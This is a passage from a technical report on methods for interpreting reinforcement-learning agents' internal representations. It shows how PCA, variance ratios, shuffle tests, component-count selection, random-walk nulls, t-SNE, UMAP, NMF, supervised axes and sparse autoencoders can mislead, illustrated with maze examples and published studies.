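Goals on the right often make "right" the first action, so a component that runs from left to right fits both goal position and first action. When the agent starts in the middle cell of the five-cell corridor, with step costs and no discounting, goals in cells 1, 2, 4 and 5 have PC1 scores of 3.15, 1.95, −1.95 and −3.15. The points form a gradient when coloured by goal position, and two groups with a wide gap between them when coloured by first action. A straight line in goal position accounts for 99.2% of the variation in these scores, and the first action accounts for 94.8%. These figures are this report's own arithmetic, as are those in the other worked examples below.

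Here the table is enough to show that PC1 reflects goal position, because the step counts don't depend on the start cell. If the agent starts in cell 1 instead, "right" is the first action for every goal from cell 2 to cell 5, but the table and the scores stay the same.

Nobody has a formula for the numbers in a trained agent, but there are two ways to separate the labels. One is to hold a variable fixed. Goals in cells 1 and 2 share the first action "left" but still differ by 1.20 on PC1, so the first action cannot fully explain PC1.

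The other is to choose tasks in which the variables do not vary together. In the 4×4 mazes of Wieczorek and colleagues, the agent starts in the bottom left corner. Without a wall, three goals require "right" as the first action, three require "up", and the other nine allow either. A wall directly to the right of the start makes "up" the only useful first action for all 14 remaining goals, including those in the bottom row. A wall directly above the start likewise makes "right" the only useful first action. If a component follows goal position, the 14 goals in such a maze should spread along it in the usual order. If it follows the first action, they should bunch together. The wall may also shift all 14 points by the same amount, but this would not change their spread within the maze.

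These 28 tasks would be a useful test of a result that Wieczorek and colleagues report. They train one network to compress each teacher's Q-matrix into a five-number message, and another network, the student, to act on that message. When they trained the messages to help the student, the messages varied gradually with the goal and split clearly by the student's first step. Wieczorek and colleagues conclude that this training had moved the messages from describing the maze towards describing the policy. That may well be right, but a component that encoded only the goal's position would also produce some of the split.

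Some variables cannot be separated, whichever mazes the analyst picks. If every goal gives the same reward and every step carries the same penalty, the value of the start cell depends only on the number of steps to the goal. To separate value from distance, the analyst has to change the rewards, for example by halving the reward at some goals.

### Variance between and within groups

To turn an impression of clusters into a number, one can compare how far the groups lie apart with how far the points scatter inside them. Let $m_{ij}$ be the $j$-th point in group $i$, $\bar m_i$ the mean of that group, $M_i$ its size and $\bar m$ the mean of all $M$ points in $N$ groups. Wieczorek and colleagues use

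$$V_{\text{within}}=\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{j=1}^{M_i}(m_{ij}-\bar m_i)^2,\qquad V_{\text{between}}=\sum_{i=1}^{N}M_i(\bar m_i-\bar m)^2,$$

$$\beta=\frac{V_{\text{between}}}{V_{\text{within}}+V_{\text{between}}},\qquad F=\frac{V_{\text{between}}/(N-1)}{V_{\text{within}}/(M-N)}.$$

They call the first two quantities variances, although both are sums of squares. The share $\beta$ runs from 0, when all groups have the same mean, to 1, when all the points in each group coincide. The F-ratio also accounts for the chance differences that arise among many small groups.

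For the four corridor goals grouped by first action, the group means are 2.55 and −2.55. The sum of squares is 26.0 between groups and 1.44 within them, which gives $\beta=0.948$ and $F=36$. If the groups did not differ, the probability of an F this large would be 0.027. The label passes the test even though the first action has no influence on the scores, because an F-ratio measures association and will also be large for a label that is closely correlated with the right one.

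F can also be significant when the effect is small. Wieczorek and colleagues compared 210 messages in 15 groups, so the degrees of freedom are 14 and 195, and the critical value at $p=0.05$ is 1.74. That corresponds to a $\beta$ of only 0.11, and randomly formed groups would average about 0.07. With this many tasks, $\beta$ is more informative than whether F is significant.

A strong variable can hide a weaker one, because variation from anything other than the grouping variable counts as scatter within the groups. Suppose that walls account for 80% of the variance in 210 tasks like these, goals for 15% and training noise for 5%, and that the effects are additive. Grouping by goal gives an F of about 2.5. If the analyst first subtracts the mean of each maze, the F for goals rises to about 39. It therefore helps to compute the goal's share within each maze as well as over all of them.

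### Regression and shuffled labels

Regression handles several variables at once, including those that don't form groups. The analyst fits the scores $t_i$ on one component as

$$t_i=b_0+b_1x_i+b_2y_i+b_3a_i+e_i,$$

where $x_i$ and $y_i$ are the goal's coordinates, $a_i$ is 1 if the first action is "right" and 0 otherwise, and $e_i$ is what remains. If the fit hardly improves when $a_i$ joins the coordinates, the first action adds little to what position already explains.

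This works only if the model can capture how the scores vary with position. In the corridor, the scores follow a curve in goal position, and the table does not include the first action. If the model allows only a straight line for position, the first action accounts for the departure from that line. Position and first action together then fit the four scores perfectly, with each cell further right lowering the score by 1.20 and a change in first action from "left" to "right" lowering it by another 1.50. Adding curved terms for position, or treating each goal cell as its own category, removes this spurious effect of the first action when there are enough tasks to estimate the extra terms.

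The tables for F and for regression coefficients assume independent, normally distributed errors. Goals in a maze form a complete, regular set, so this assumption is doubtful from the start. Wieczorek and colleagues also compare messages of five numbers each, whereas the usual critical values apply to single numbers. Shuffling the labels avoids both problems:

1. Compute the statistic, for example F, with the true labels.
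2. Keep the points fixed, reassign the labels at random and compute the statistic again.
3. Repeat this $B$ times and count the $b$ shuffles that do at least as well as the true labels.
4. Report $p=(b+1)/(B+1)$.

With four goals and two first actions, there are only six ways to assign the labels. The true assignment and the one with the two actions swapped both give the largest possible F. The p-value is therefore 1/3, compared with 0.027 from the standard table, so four tasks are too few to show an effect.

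The shuffle has to respect the structure of the data. To test goals while holding walls fixed, the analyst shuffles goal labels only among tasks with the same wall. Shuffling individual time steps within an episode is misleading, because labels that jump at random match smooth data less often than a smooth but irrelevant label would. Swapping labels between whole episodes, or shifting them in time, keeps them smooth.

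Shuffling the colours also helps test whether a pattern seen in the plot could be due to chance. A colleague who has never seen the data gets 20 plots, one with the true colours and 19 with shuffled ones, and tries to pick out the one that looks different. A random guess would be right one time in 20.

### A probe on two components and on all of them

A linear probe reverses the regression and predicts the variable from the scores. Comparing a probe fitted to PC1 and PC2 with one fitted to all components shows how much information about the variable the plot leaves out. In the strip six cells long and two high, a probe on the first two components does no better than chance at predicting whether the goal is in the top or bottom row, but a probe on all components is always correct because PC3 separates the rows.

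The probe has to be tested on tasks it was not fitted on, because with nine tasks and eight nonzero components, a linear model can fit any labels, including random ones.

In *Intrinsic Goals for Autonomous Agents*, Kutscher, Keller and colleagues (2026) used probes of this kind on whole layers. Their agents, which learn without any external reward, control a simulated fruit fly that walks on a ball. The network that picks the actions contains a 256-unit long short-term memory (LSTM) layer, a recurrent layer similar to a GRU. The probe used activity from 15 to 8 seconds before a turn to predict whether the fly would turn left or right. The researchers divided the turns into five parts, fitted the probe to four and tested it on the fifth. They measured balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracy on left turns and on right turns, which is 50% for a probe that always gives the more common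 answer.

For the agent that best matched real flies, balanced accuracy was 82%. The researchers also fitted a probe using only the fly's forward and turning speed in the same seven seconds, and it reached 75%. The ForageWorld decoder also needed a baseline of this kind.

How the data are divided between training and testing also matters. This agent was trained with DIAYN ("Diversity is All You Need"), which gives it several distinct skills. It kept one skill throughout each 30-minute test run, and some skills turn mostly left and others mostly right. The network receives the skill as an input, so a probe could identify the run and predict its usual direction. Holding out whole runs would rule this out, whereas testing on turns from the same runs doesn't. In a maze study, the equivalent is to hold out all the steps of an episode, or all the tasks with a particular goal.

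### How many components to keep

Parallel analysis compares the components with those of a scrambled table. Dobriban and Owen (2017), in *Deterministic parallel analysis*, trace it to Horn in 1965 and describe the version in common use:

1. Centre the table and shuffle the entries of each column separately. Every column keeps its variance, but the relations between columns disappear.
2. Run PCA on the shuffled table, and repeat with new shuffles, 19 times by default.
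3. Keep PC1 if it is larger than PC1 in every shuffled table, then compare PC2 with PC2, and so on.
4. Stop at the first component that fails.

If the columns are unrelated, the true table is one of 20 equivalent tables and has the largest PC1 with probability 1/20, so 5% of the time the method finds a component that isn't there.

Dobriban (2017) proves in *Permutation methods for factor analysis and PCA* that parallel analysis reliably selects large components under certain conditions but tends to miss smaller ones beside them. Dobriban and Owen call the cause shadowing. The shuffled columns still contain the largest component's variance, which counts as noise and raises the threshold for every other component.

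Maze tables invite this problem. Take the earlier example of 3×3 mazes with nine goals and eight wall positions, where goals and walls each supply half of the variance. That makes 72 tasks with 36 Q-values each. Dobriban and Owen's deterministic version replaces the shuffling by a formula for the largest component of pure noise. With $n$ rows and $p$ columns of equal variance, this component holds a share of about

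$$\frac{(1+\sqrt{p/n})^2}{p},$$

or 8.1% here. The two leading goal components, with 21.4% each, pass easily. The seven wall components, with 7.1% each, all fail, although the example contains no noise at all. Dobriban and Owen's remedy is deflation: subtract each accepted component from the table before testing the next. Without the two goal components, the threshold drops to roughly 4.6% of the original variance, and the walls pass.

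Jha (2026), in *Nonparametric Identification of Latent Dimension under Heavy-Tailed and Mixed-Signals*, argues that the newer versions still suffer from shadowing, and that noise with frequent extreme values causes further errors. In a simulation with twelve components, making one six times as strong inflated the components of the shuffled tables. Jha proposes replacing each entry with its rank within its column and then shuffling as before. This could suit Q-matrices, where bumps and filler values for walls produce outliers. However, the method assumes continuous entries, and undiscounted step counts contain many ties.

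Held-out reconstruction instead tests how many components help to predict missing entries. Leaving out whole tasks and reconstructing them with components computed from the rest doesn't work. *Automatic dimensionality selection for principal component analysis models with the ignorance score* (2019) explains that the left-out rows are used twice, first to compute their own scores and then to measure the error. The error therefore never rises as components are added. *Cross-Validation for Unsupervised Learning* (2009) notes that leaving out only columns fails in a similar way, and recommends leaving out scattered entries or rectangular blocks.

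*Bi-cross-validation of the SVD and the nonnegative matrix factorization* (2009) develops the version with blocks. Split the rows and the columns into two sets each, so that the table falls into four blocks:

$$X=\begin{pmatrix}A&B\\C&D\end{pmatrix}.$$

The method hides $A$, reduces $D$ to $k$ components and predicts $\hat A=B\,D_k^{+}C$, where $D_k^{+}$ is the pseudo-inverse of the reduced block. Multiplying by it generalises division. For example, if each block is a single number, with $B=3$, $C=4$ and $D=2$, then one component gives $\hat A=3\times4/2=6$. The method keeps the number of components with the lowest error. Leaving out half the rows and half the columns performed well in simulations. *Robust Rank Estimation for Noisy Matrices* (2025) cautions that the number of possible blocks and the computing time grow quickly together.

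Neither method counts task variables: the corridor's arch can pass both tests with two components.

### Stability over seeds and tasks

Retraining the agents from other random starts, or seeds, shows how much of a plot comes from chance in training. Repeating the PCA without some of the tasks shows how much the plot depends on the choice of tasks. A plot that passes one of these checks can still fail the other.

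Comparing components one at a time is too strict when they explain equal variance, as the two leading ones do in the open 3×3 grid. Leaving out the goal in the top right corner leaves eight goals that are symmetric about the diagonal through that corner. This symmetry forces the two leading components to run along the diagonals, but the map of the goals is almost the same as with all nine.

To compare the planes instead, the analyst can put the loadings of PC1 and PC2 from one analysis into the columns of a matrix $A_1$ and those from the other into $A_2$. The singular values of $A_1^{\top}A_2$ are the cosines of the angles between the two planes. If both are close to 1, the planes nearly coincide, even if the axes within them have turned or changed sign. Units in separately trained networks don't correspond, so for hidden activity the analyst can compare the scores of the same tasks, after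 rotating one plot to match the other as closely as possible.

The share $\beta$ and the accuracy of a probe don't depend on the direction of the axes when computed on the whole plane, so they are good numbers to report for every seed. Leaving out seeds that look wrong defeats the purpose of reporting every seed, unless the rule for leaving them out was set in advance and doesn't depend on the plot.

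### Smooth curves from random walks

Parallel analysis doesn't cover one null case for plots of moments, the random walk, in which each position is the previous one plus a random step, $x_t=x_{t-1}+\xi_t$. In a space with many dimensions, random steps are nearly at right angles to each other. If the steps have length 1 and are exactly at right angles, the first three positions can be written as (1,0,0), (1,1,0) and (1,1,1). After centring, their scores are −0.71, 0 and 0.71 on PC1, and −0.24, 0.47 and −0.24 on PC2. PC1 holds 75% of the variance and PC2 holds 25%. The scores form the same arch that goals in a three-cell corridor produce, with time in place of goal position.

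Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein (2018), in *PCA of high dimensional random walks with comparison to neural network training*, work out the case of a long walk with far more dimensions than steps. Component $k$ then holds a share of

$$\rho_k=\frac{6}{\pi^2k^2}$$

of the variance, which is 61% for PC1, 15% for PC2 and 7% for PC3. The scores on component $k$ follow $\cos(\pi kt/n)$, where $n$ is the number of steps. PC1 thus changes steadily from beginning to end, and since $\cos2\theta=2\cos^2\theta-1$, plotting PC2 against PC1 gives a parabola. Pairs of later components give loops and figure-of-eight shapes known as Lissajous curves. A simulated walk of 1,000 steps in 10,000 dimensions matched these curves closely.

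Colouring a plot of a random walk by time within the episode gives a perfect gradient along PC1, although the walk has no goal or plan. Colouring by distance to the goal does the same when an agent walks straight there, because the distance then falls with time. Parallel analysis does not catch this, because it shuffles each column and so destroys the order in time that creates the curve. In a table of 1,000 rows and 10,000 columns, the largest component of pure noise holds about 0.2% of the variance. The walk's first component holds 61%, which is several hundred times larger, so it passes the test.

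The right comparison is a simulated walk with the same number of steps and dimensions. Hidden activity in a GRU or an LSTM cannot grow without limit, so a walk with a pull towards a central point is more realistic than a free one. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein find that such a walk first behaves like a free one and then wanders at a fixed distance from the centre. A stronger pull spreads the variance more evenly over the components. They also examined the weights of two image classifiers during training and found that the components' variances resembled those of a random walk with a steady drift.

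As a second test, the analyst computes the components from half of a set of repeated episodes and projects the other half onto those components. Independent random walks in many dimensions have almost no variance along each other's components, so they don't explain a curve that reappears in the second half. A real process can also trace an arch, and the arch's turning point may be meaningful if it coincides in several runs with an event that the researchers measured separately.

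### Untrained networks and searches over components

An untrained network can produce a tidy map. The teacher networks of Wieczorek and colleagues feed the column $x$ and row $y$ of the agent's cell into a first layer of ten units. Before training, the summed input of each unit is $w_1x+w_2y+b$, with random $w_1$, $w_2$ and $b$. Because all ten sums depend linearly on the same two coordinates, two components account for 100% of their variance, and a plot shows the 4×4 maze as a slanted grid. The activation function, which sets negative values to zero, bends this grid but doesn't usually destroy it. Running an untrained copy of the network on the same inputs shows how much of a plot comes from the input and the architecture.

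Kutscher and colleagues include a control of this kind. In real flies, the difference in activity between the left and right sides of one brain region goes with turning speed, and the sum goes with forward speed. The researchers looked for a similar pair among the first ten components of the LSTM layer. They scaled each component to unit variance and gave every pair $(i,j)$ the score

$$S_{ij}=|r(\mathrm{PC}_i-\mathrm{PC}_j,\ \omega)|+|r(\mathrm{PC}_i+\mathrm{PC}_j,\ v)|,$$

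where $r$ is the correlation over time, $\omega$ the turning speed and $v$ the forward speed. Then they selected the pair with the highest score:

| | Selected pair | Difference with turning speed | Sum with forward speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained DIAYN agent | PC2 and PC8 | 0.153 | 0.413 |
| Untrained copy | PC5 and PC10 | 0.021 | 0.113 |
| Real flies | two sides of the brain region | 0.191 | 0.429 |

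The search finds a "best" pair in any network, including one with random weights, so the evidence for the result is the gap between the trained and untrained networks, not the existence of a pair. Even so, the trained agent's correlations correspond to only 2% of the variance in turning speed and 17% of the variance in forward speed.

Such a search makes ordinary p-values invalid. Ten components form 45 pairs. If each pair had a 5% chance of passing some threshold by luck, and the pairs were independent, the chance of at least one passing would be $1-0.95^{45}$, or about 90%. The pairs aren't independent because they share components. This lowers the figure, but it stays far above 5%. A simple correction is to divide the p-value threshold of 0.05 by 45, which gives about 0.001.

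That correction would still not be enough here, because the data are 30,456 time bins of about half a second each and neighbouring bins are alike, so the effective number of observations is much smaller. If the bins were independent, even the untrained network's correlation of 0.021 would be 3.7 standard errors from zero and would pass the corrected threshold.

The score has two weaknesses. Scores on different components are uncorrelated, so the correlation of a sum with $v$ is the sum of the two components' correlations with $v$, divided by $\sqrt2$. Pairing a component whose correlation with forward speed is 0.58 with one whose correlation is zero also gives 0.41, so the second number in the table doesn't show that both components correlate with forward speed. The score also depends on the components' signs, which are arbitrary in PCA. Flipping the sign of PC8 turns the sum into the difference.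 Trying both signs would remove this dependence but would raise the number of candidates from 45 to 90.

One untrained copy is too few to estimate how much the search's results vary without learning. Kutscher and colleagues also trained each agent from a single seed. The untrained network controlled its own simulated fly, so its movements and sensations differed from the trained agent's, which may explain some of the gap between their results. Replaying the trained agent's sensations to many networks with random weights would show how much the untrained result varies and remove the difference in sensations.

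A shuffle test can account for the search if it repeats the whole search for each shuffle. The analyst shifts the speeds in time relative to the activity, goes through all the pairs again and records the highest score. After a few hundred shuffles, the analyst compares the true highest score with the recorded ones. The analyst can also select the pair on five of the nine runs and measure its correlations on the other four, where the selection cannot inflate them.

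## Other projections: t-SNE, UMAP, non-negative factorisation and supervised axes

A plot of two principal components can miss a variable that has little variance or spreads over many directions, as it did the walls in the example with nine goals and eight wall positions in 3×3 mazes. Other methods preserve something other than variance. The main question for each is whether it would show goals or walls that PCA hides, or show groups that don't exist.

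### Matching neighbours

t-SNE, short for t-distributed stochastic neighbour embedding, tries to keep each point's nearest neighbours close to it. Bergam, Snoeck and Verma (2025), in *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably*, set out the steps. For every pair of points, the algorithm turns their distance $r_{ij}$ in the original table into a weight $w_{ij}=e^{-r_{ij}^2/2\sigma_i^2}$, which is close to 1 for near points and close to 0 for distant ones. The share

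$$P_{j|i}=\frac{w_{ij}}{\sum_{k\neq i}w_{ik}}$$

is the probability of picking $j$ as a neighbour of $i$. The analyst chooses the perplexity, which is roughly the number of neighbours each point should have, and the algorithm adjusts each $\sigma_i$ to match it. Averaging the two directions and dividing by the number of points gives $P_{ij}$. In the plot, the corresponding $Q_{ij}$ is proportional to $1/(1+d_{ij}^2)$, where $d_{ij}$ is the distance on the page. The algorithm then moves the points to minimise $\sum P_{ij}\log(P_{ij}/Q_{ij})$. Drawing two close neighbours far apart adds a lot to this sum, whereas drawing two distant points at the wrong distance adds little.

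UMAP builds a graph that links each point to a fixed number of nearest neighbours, then pulls linked points together in the plot and pushes others apart. *Low-dimensional embeddings of high-dimensional data* (De Bodt, Diaz-Papkovich and colleagues, 2025) lists t-SNE and UMAP under neighbour preservation and gives visualising clusters as their typical use.

By matching neighbours, t-SNE can reveal the walls in the 3×3 example. Moving the goal to an adjacent cell changes a task's row by a squared distance of 9, and changing the wall changes it by 21.3 (own arithmetic, as for the other worked examples below). A task's nearest neighbours therefore have the same wall and an adjacent goal. With a perplexity of 5, more than 80% of each task's neighbour probability falls on tasks with the same wall, so t-SNE should produce eight clusters, one for each wall. With a perplexity of 30, the share is only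 40% to 60%, and the clusters may merge. The arrangement of the clusters would mean nothing, because all eight walls are equally far apart.

### Sizes, distances and settings

*How to Use t-SNE Effectively* (Wattenberg, Viégas and Johnson, 2016) tests t-SNE on data with known structure. Two clusters came out about the same size even though one was ten times as spread out, because each $\sigma_i$ adapts to the local density. In another test, with three clusters of 50 points each, one pair was five times as far apart as another. The plot showed this difference at a perplexity of 50, but lower values made the clusters look equidistant. With 200 points per cluster, none of the settings tried showed the difference. A perplexity of 2 produced clear clumps from random noise.

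Bergam and colleagues trace part of the problem to the fact that adding the same constant $C$ to every squared distance between different points leaves a t-SNE plot unchanged. The addition multiplies the numerator of $P_{j|i}$ and every term of its denominator by $\exp(-C/2\sigma_i^2)$, so the factor cancels. For example, if squared distances are 1 within each of two groups and 9 between them, points in different groups are three times as far apart as points in the same group. Adding 99 makes the squared distances 100 and 108, so points in different groups are now only 4% further apart than points in the same group, but t-SNE produces the same plot.

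Independent training errors in a table with many columns add roughly the same amount to the squared distance between any two tasks. t-SNE largely ignores that amount, which helps it find faint groups, but even a plot that separates them clearly doesn't show how faint they are.

Nearly equidistant data cause the opposite problem. Bergam and colleagues changed the squared distances among 200 equidistant points by at most 1% and got very different plots. If a study fixes the goal and varies only the wall, and the walls have unrelated effects of equal strength, small training errors could therefore determine the whole plot. The researchers also found that adding a single point at the mean of two high-dimensional clusters made the clusters disappear from the plot. An analyst who adds the average Q-matrix as a reference point could accidentally hide clusters in the same way.

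They also prove that t-SNE cannot show one point as extremely far from all the others. A maze whose wall cuts the agent off from the goal may have a very unusual Q-matrix. PCA would probably show that maze as an outlier, but t-SNE may place it among the ordinary mazes.

### Atari maps and an elephant

t-SNE has a long history in work on deep agents. In 2015, Mnih and colleagues used it to plot the last hidden layer of their deep Q-network while it played Space Invaders, with each game state coloured by its predicted value. Some states with similar values lay close together although they looked different on the screen. Zahavy and colleagues followed in 2016 with maps for other Atari games, which they coloured by hand-picked game variables.

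Some order by value is unsurprising, since each Q-value is a weighted sum of that layer's activity. The islands in such maps are harder to interpret because consecutive frames are nearly identical. An agent that acts 15 times a second produces 30 close neighbours in two seconds of play, so an island may be one stretch of a game rather than a situation that recurs. Keeping only frames that are far apart in time reduces this risk.

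In biology, Chari and Pachter (2023) criticised t-SNE and UMAP plots in *The specious art of single-cell genomics*. They compared each cell's 30 nearest neighbours in the full gene data with its 30 nearest neighbours in the plot. The average dissimilarity, which is 1 when the two sets share no members, was consistently above 0.7. Changing the number of neighbours from 5 to 50 made some groups appear or vanish. They also trained a network to arrange the cells in the shape of an elephant, and this plot preserved distances between and within cell types about as well as t-SNE and UMAP did.

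Lause, Berens and Kobak (2024), in *The art of seeing the elephant in the room*, reproduced the elephant result but rejected the conclusion, because these methods are not designed to preserve distances. They instead measured how often a point's neighbours in the plot belong to its own class. This share was above 90% for t-SNE and UMAP and below 62% for the elephant and for two principal components. The class labels came from earlier clustering, which could have favoured methods that show clusters, but simulated data with known classes gave the same ranking.

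Both results can be right, and which one matters depends on the claim. If an analyst colours a plot of mazes by wall to see whether mazes with the same wall have similar solutions, class membership is the relevant measure. If the claim is that moving the wall changes the solution more than moving the goal does, the analyst should measure distances in the original table. Researchers often confuse these uses. *A Critical Analysis of the Usage of Dimensionality Reduction in Four Domains* (2025) found them using PCA to look for clusters, for which it is poorly suited, and reading meaning into the gaps between clusters in t-SNE and UMAP plots.

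*The art of using t-SNE for single-cell transcriptomics* (Kobak and Berens, 2019) recommends starting t-SNE from the PCA plot, which helps it keep the large-scale layout. This is a sensible default for goals because PCA often gets their layout right.

### Codes that curve through many dimensions

Suppose each hidden unit responds only when the agent is in one small region, as place cells do. As the agent walks along a corridor, the activity goes from (1, 0, 0, …) to (0, 1, 0, …) to (0, 0, 1, …). Each step points in a new direction, and the activity vectors for any two regions are $\sqrt2$ apart, however many steps separate them. A single variable, position, therefore produces a path that bends through almost as many dimensions as there are units, and no plane comes close to containing it.

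Overlap between neighbouring regions makes the bends gentler. Suppose each unit has a bell-shaped response to position in a ring-shaped corridor. If the response's standard deviation is 20% of the ring's length, PC1 and PC2 explain 99% of the variance. At 5%, they explain 39%, and reaching 80% takes six components. In a square arena that wraps around at its edges, with responses 5% as wide as the arena, the first two components explain 6%, and reaching 80% takes about 50. In *Common population codes produce extremely nonlinear neural manifolds*, De and Chaudhuri (2023) prove more generally that the number of components needed is inversely proportional to the width of the responses and grows at least exponentially with the number of variables.

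The first two components can map positions correctly even when they explain little of the variance. In the ring, PC1 and PC2 still show every position in the correct order. In the wrapped square, the first four components explain equal variance, so a plot of two may show only one of the agent's coordinates. A separate signal for the goal could also rank below dozens of position components.

Whiteley, Gray and Rubin-Delanchy (2025), in *Statistical exploration of the Manifold Hypothesis*, ran PCA on 72 photographs of a car taken from around a circle. Only the camera angle varied, but it took 20 components to explain 91.5% of the variance. They recommend keeping more than two components and then linking each point to its nearest neighbours. In flatworm cell data, the cell types overlapped in two components, while t-SNE applied to 14 components separated them better.

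Neighbour methods such as t-SNE and UMAP work in the corridor only if neighbouring units overlap. Without overlap, all cells are equally far apart, so there are no neighbours to match. Even with overlap, these methods can break a continuous shape. Chari and Pachter found that UMAP could split a rolled-up sheet into separate pieces, and Wattenberg and colleagues saw t-SNE cut a closed loop in three of five runs at a low perplexity. In a plot of states, a break like this could easily be mistaken for a wall.

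### Additive parts

Non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF) approximates a table by a product $WH$ in which no entry of either factor is negative. Each row of $H$ is a part, and $W$ contains the amount of each part in each data point, so parts cannot cancel each other. Suppose one channel of an image layer responds to walls and another to the goal, so wall pixels have activity (1, 0) and goal pixels (0, 1). PCA gives one component, wall minus goal, while NMF gives two parts, one for each object.

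Non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF) suits layers whose activation function sets negative values to zero, because their activity is never negative. It suits Q-matrices less well because step costs make many Q-values negative. The analyst has to add a constant to make every value non-negative, and the components NMF finds depend on that constant.

Interpretability researchers applied non-negative matrix factorisation to an agent trained on CoinRun, a platform game in which the agent must reach a coin at the end of each randomly generated level. They used activations from the third of five convolutional layers and treated each position in each image as one row of the matrix. They labelled 16 parts, including the coin and short and long left-facing walls. The coin part also responded to the agent's speed, which the game displays in a corner of the image.

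They got clearer parts from attributions, which estimate how much the activity at each position raises or lowers the predicted value. One example had four parts, labelled as a buzzsaw, the coin, an enemy moving left, and the agent or an enemy moving right. Walls had no part of their own. Attributions can mislead when objects occur together. Long walls and coins both mark the end of a level, so the network could split the credit between them in many ways, even giving walls a negative share, and still predict much the same value.

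The researchers then edited the network's weights to remove the buzzsaw direction. Deaths by buzzsaw rose from 0.37% to 12.76% of levels, and other failures hardly changed. The unedited agent died more often, on 32.20% of levels, when the buzzsaws were invisible, so the edited network must have had other ways of detecting visible buzzsaws.

The NMF features were also harder to interpret when the agent had trained on few levels. Two researchers judged between 6% and 23% of the features interpretable for agents trained on 300 levels, and between 70% and 96% for agents trained on 100,000. The ratings were subjective, but they suggest that an agent trained on few mazes may not have interpretable features for NMF to find.

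### Axes fitted to a named variable

Supervised methods use the labels to choose the axes. Linear discriminant analysis looks for the direction $a$ that maximises

$$\frac{a^{\top}S_B\,a}{a^{\top}S_W\,a},$$

where $S_B$ is the scatter between the group means and $S_W$ the scatter within the groups. Only the ratio counts, so a variable with little variance can still determine the axis. In the strip six cells long and two high, the goal's row appeared only in PC3, with 11.7% of the variance. A discriminant axis for the row finds that direction at once, because the scatter within each group along it is zero.

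Regression gives another kind of axis. The analyst predicts each unit's activity from the task variables, such as the goal's column and the wall's position, which is the reverse of what a linear probe does. One variable's coefficients across all units form a vector, and that vector is the variable's axis.

Demixed PCA also uses labels but keeps PCA's aim of reconstructing the data. To find axes for walls, the analyst averages all tasks that have the same wall and subtracts the overall mean, which gives a table $X_{\text{wall}}$ of wall effects alone. With one task in each column, the method finds a decoder $D$ and an encoder $F$, both limited to a few dimensions, that minimise

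$$\|X_{\text{wall}}-F\,D\,X\|^2.$$

Demixing does the same for goals and for combinations of goal and wall. In the example with eight walls, it removes the goals from the plot completely, but the variance due to walls is still spread equally over seven directions, so two demixed axes show 2/7, or 29%, of it. The averages also separate wall effects from goal effects only if every wall occurs with every goal, which is impossible when a wall can stand on a goal cell.

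Like a linear probe, a supervised axis can fit labels by chance, so the analyst should fit it on some of the tasks and plot only the others. Suppose training errors add a little noise to each of the 36 columns in the 3×3 example, and someone assigns its 72 tasks to two groups at random. There is then a 59% chance that some direction separates the groups perfectly.

### Sparse autoencoders

An autoencoder is a network that learns to reproduce its input through a hidden code. The network that Wieczorek and colleagues use to compress Q-matrices into five-number messages is an autoencoder with a narrow code. A sparse autoencoder has a code wider than the layer under study, but only a few of the code's numbers are nonzero at a time. *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (2026) explains that the code is wider because a policy represents more quantities than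 a layer has units. Each unit therefore mixes several quantities, and a wider code can give each quantity its own direction. PCA cannot do this because it has at most as many directions as the layer has units.

DuPlessie's *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability in Reinforcement Learning Models* applies a sparse autoencoder to a deep Q-network that plays Ms. Pacman. The network's last hidden layer has 512 units, and the autoencoder's code has 2,048 features, at most 50 of which are active on any frame. One feature is active when the player moves left along the bottom of the screen, and it discourages turning back. Another is active when the player is losing its last life.

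DuPlessie considers the second feature surprising, because no action can affect the score by then. But a deep Q-network has to predict future reward, and a feature that detects the end of the game helps it predict zero. About 80% of the features were never active in 1,000 test games. If 50 features are active on every frame, the remaining 410 or so are each active on 12% of frames on average. DuPlessie considers a feature unlikely to be interpretable if it is active on more than 10%. The two examples show only that some features are readable.

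Newer work tries to make naming the features less subjective. *Interpretable GOHR Agents via Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) studies agents that sort shapes into buckets under hidden rules. The autoencoder's code must also predict the agent's action preferences, and the evaluation measures how many of a concept's decisions the features cover when each feature must be precise. *Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies* (2026) studies robot policies that follow written instructions. It scores features against events in the robot's behaviour that the researchers identify without the autoencoder, and warns against assuming that the features will be cleanly separated. *Do VLAs Know They Will Fail?* (2026) trains 2,048 features on 500 robot runs to look for patterns that accompany success or failure.

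In a maze agent, a sparse autoencoder could give a small goal signal its own feature even if position dominates the leading components. It could also split a continuous variable into separate features for goals on the left, in the middle and on the right, where PCA would show one gradient.

### The methods compared

| Method | What it preserves | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| PCA | As much variance as possible | Hides variables with little variance or many equal directions |
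| t-SNE | Near neighbours | Exaggerates weak groups; sizes and gaps are unreliable |
| UMAP | Links in a neighbour graph | Breaks continuous shapes into islands |
| NMF | The table, as a sum of non-negative parts | Mixes or splits objects; depends on the number of parts |
| Discriminant axes | Separation between labelled groups | Separates random labels when there are few tasks |
| Regression axes | Changes in activity that go with a variable | Confuses variables that occur together |
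| Demixed PCA | Average effects of each labelled variable | Mixes effects when some combinations are missing |
| Sparse autoencoder | The activity, rebuilt from a few active features | Leaves many features unused; splits continuous variables |

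## Whether the agent uses what a component shows

The scores on a component can follow the goal's position even if the agent doesn't use that component to find its way. Someone who concludes that the agent does use it is reasoning that the component varies with the goal, that the agent's representation therefore contains the goal's position, and that the agent therefore acts on that information, and any of these steps may be wrong.

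A component may vary with something that is only correlated with the goal, such as the cells the agent passes through on its way there.

A component may also describe a group of agents rather than any one of them. Wieczorek and colleagues trained a separate teacher for each maze, so the components of the teachers' Q-matrices describe differences between teachers. A teacher trained on only one goal does not need to distinguish it from others. Asking whether a network uses a goal component makes sense only if the network handles several goals, as their student network does when it acts on the five-number messages.

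A network may contain the goal's position without using it. In *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context*, Lepori, Linzen and colleagues (2026) call a representation "deployable" in a given context if it plays a causal role in the model's response, and "inert" otherwise. An analyst may still be able to decode an inert representation, so a linear probe, which tests only decoding, cannot tell the two apart. Telling them apart requires an intervention, in which the analyst changes the representation and checks whether the behaviour changes.

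### The gap that decides an action

An agent that follows its Q-matrix picks the largest Q-value in its cell, so adding the same number to all four changes no decision. In the 4×4 mazes, where each action costs 0.1 and the goal brings 2, the exact Q-values without a wall in the way are as follows (own arithmetic, as for the other worked examples below):

| Steps to the goal | Move towards it | Move away from it | Gap |
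|---|---|---|---|
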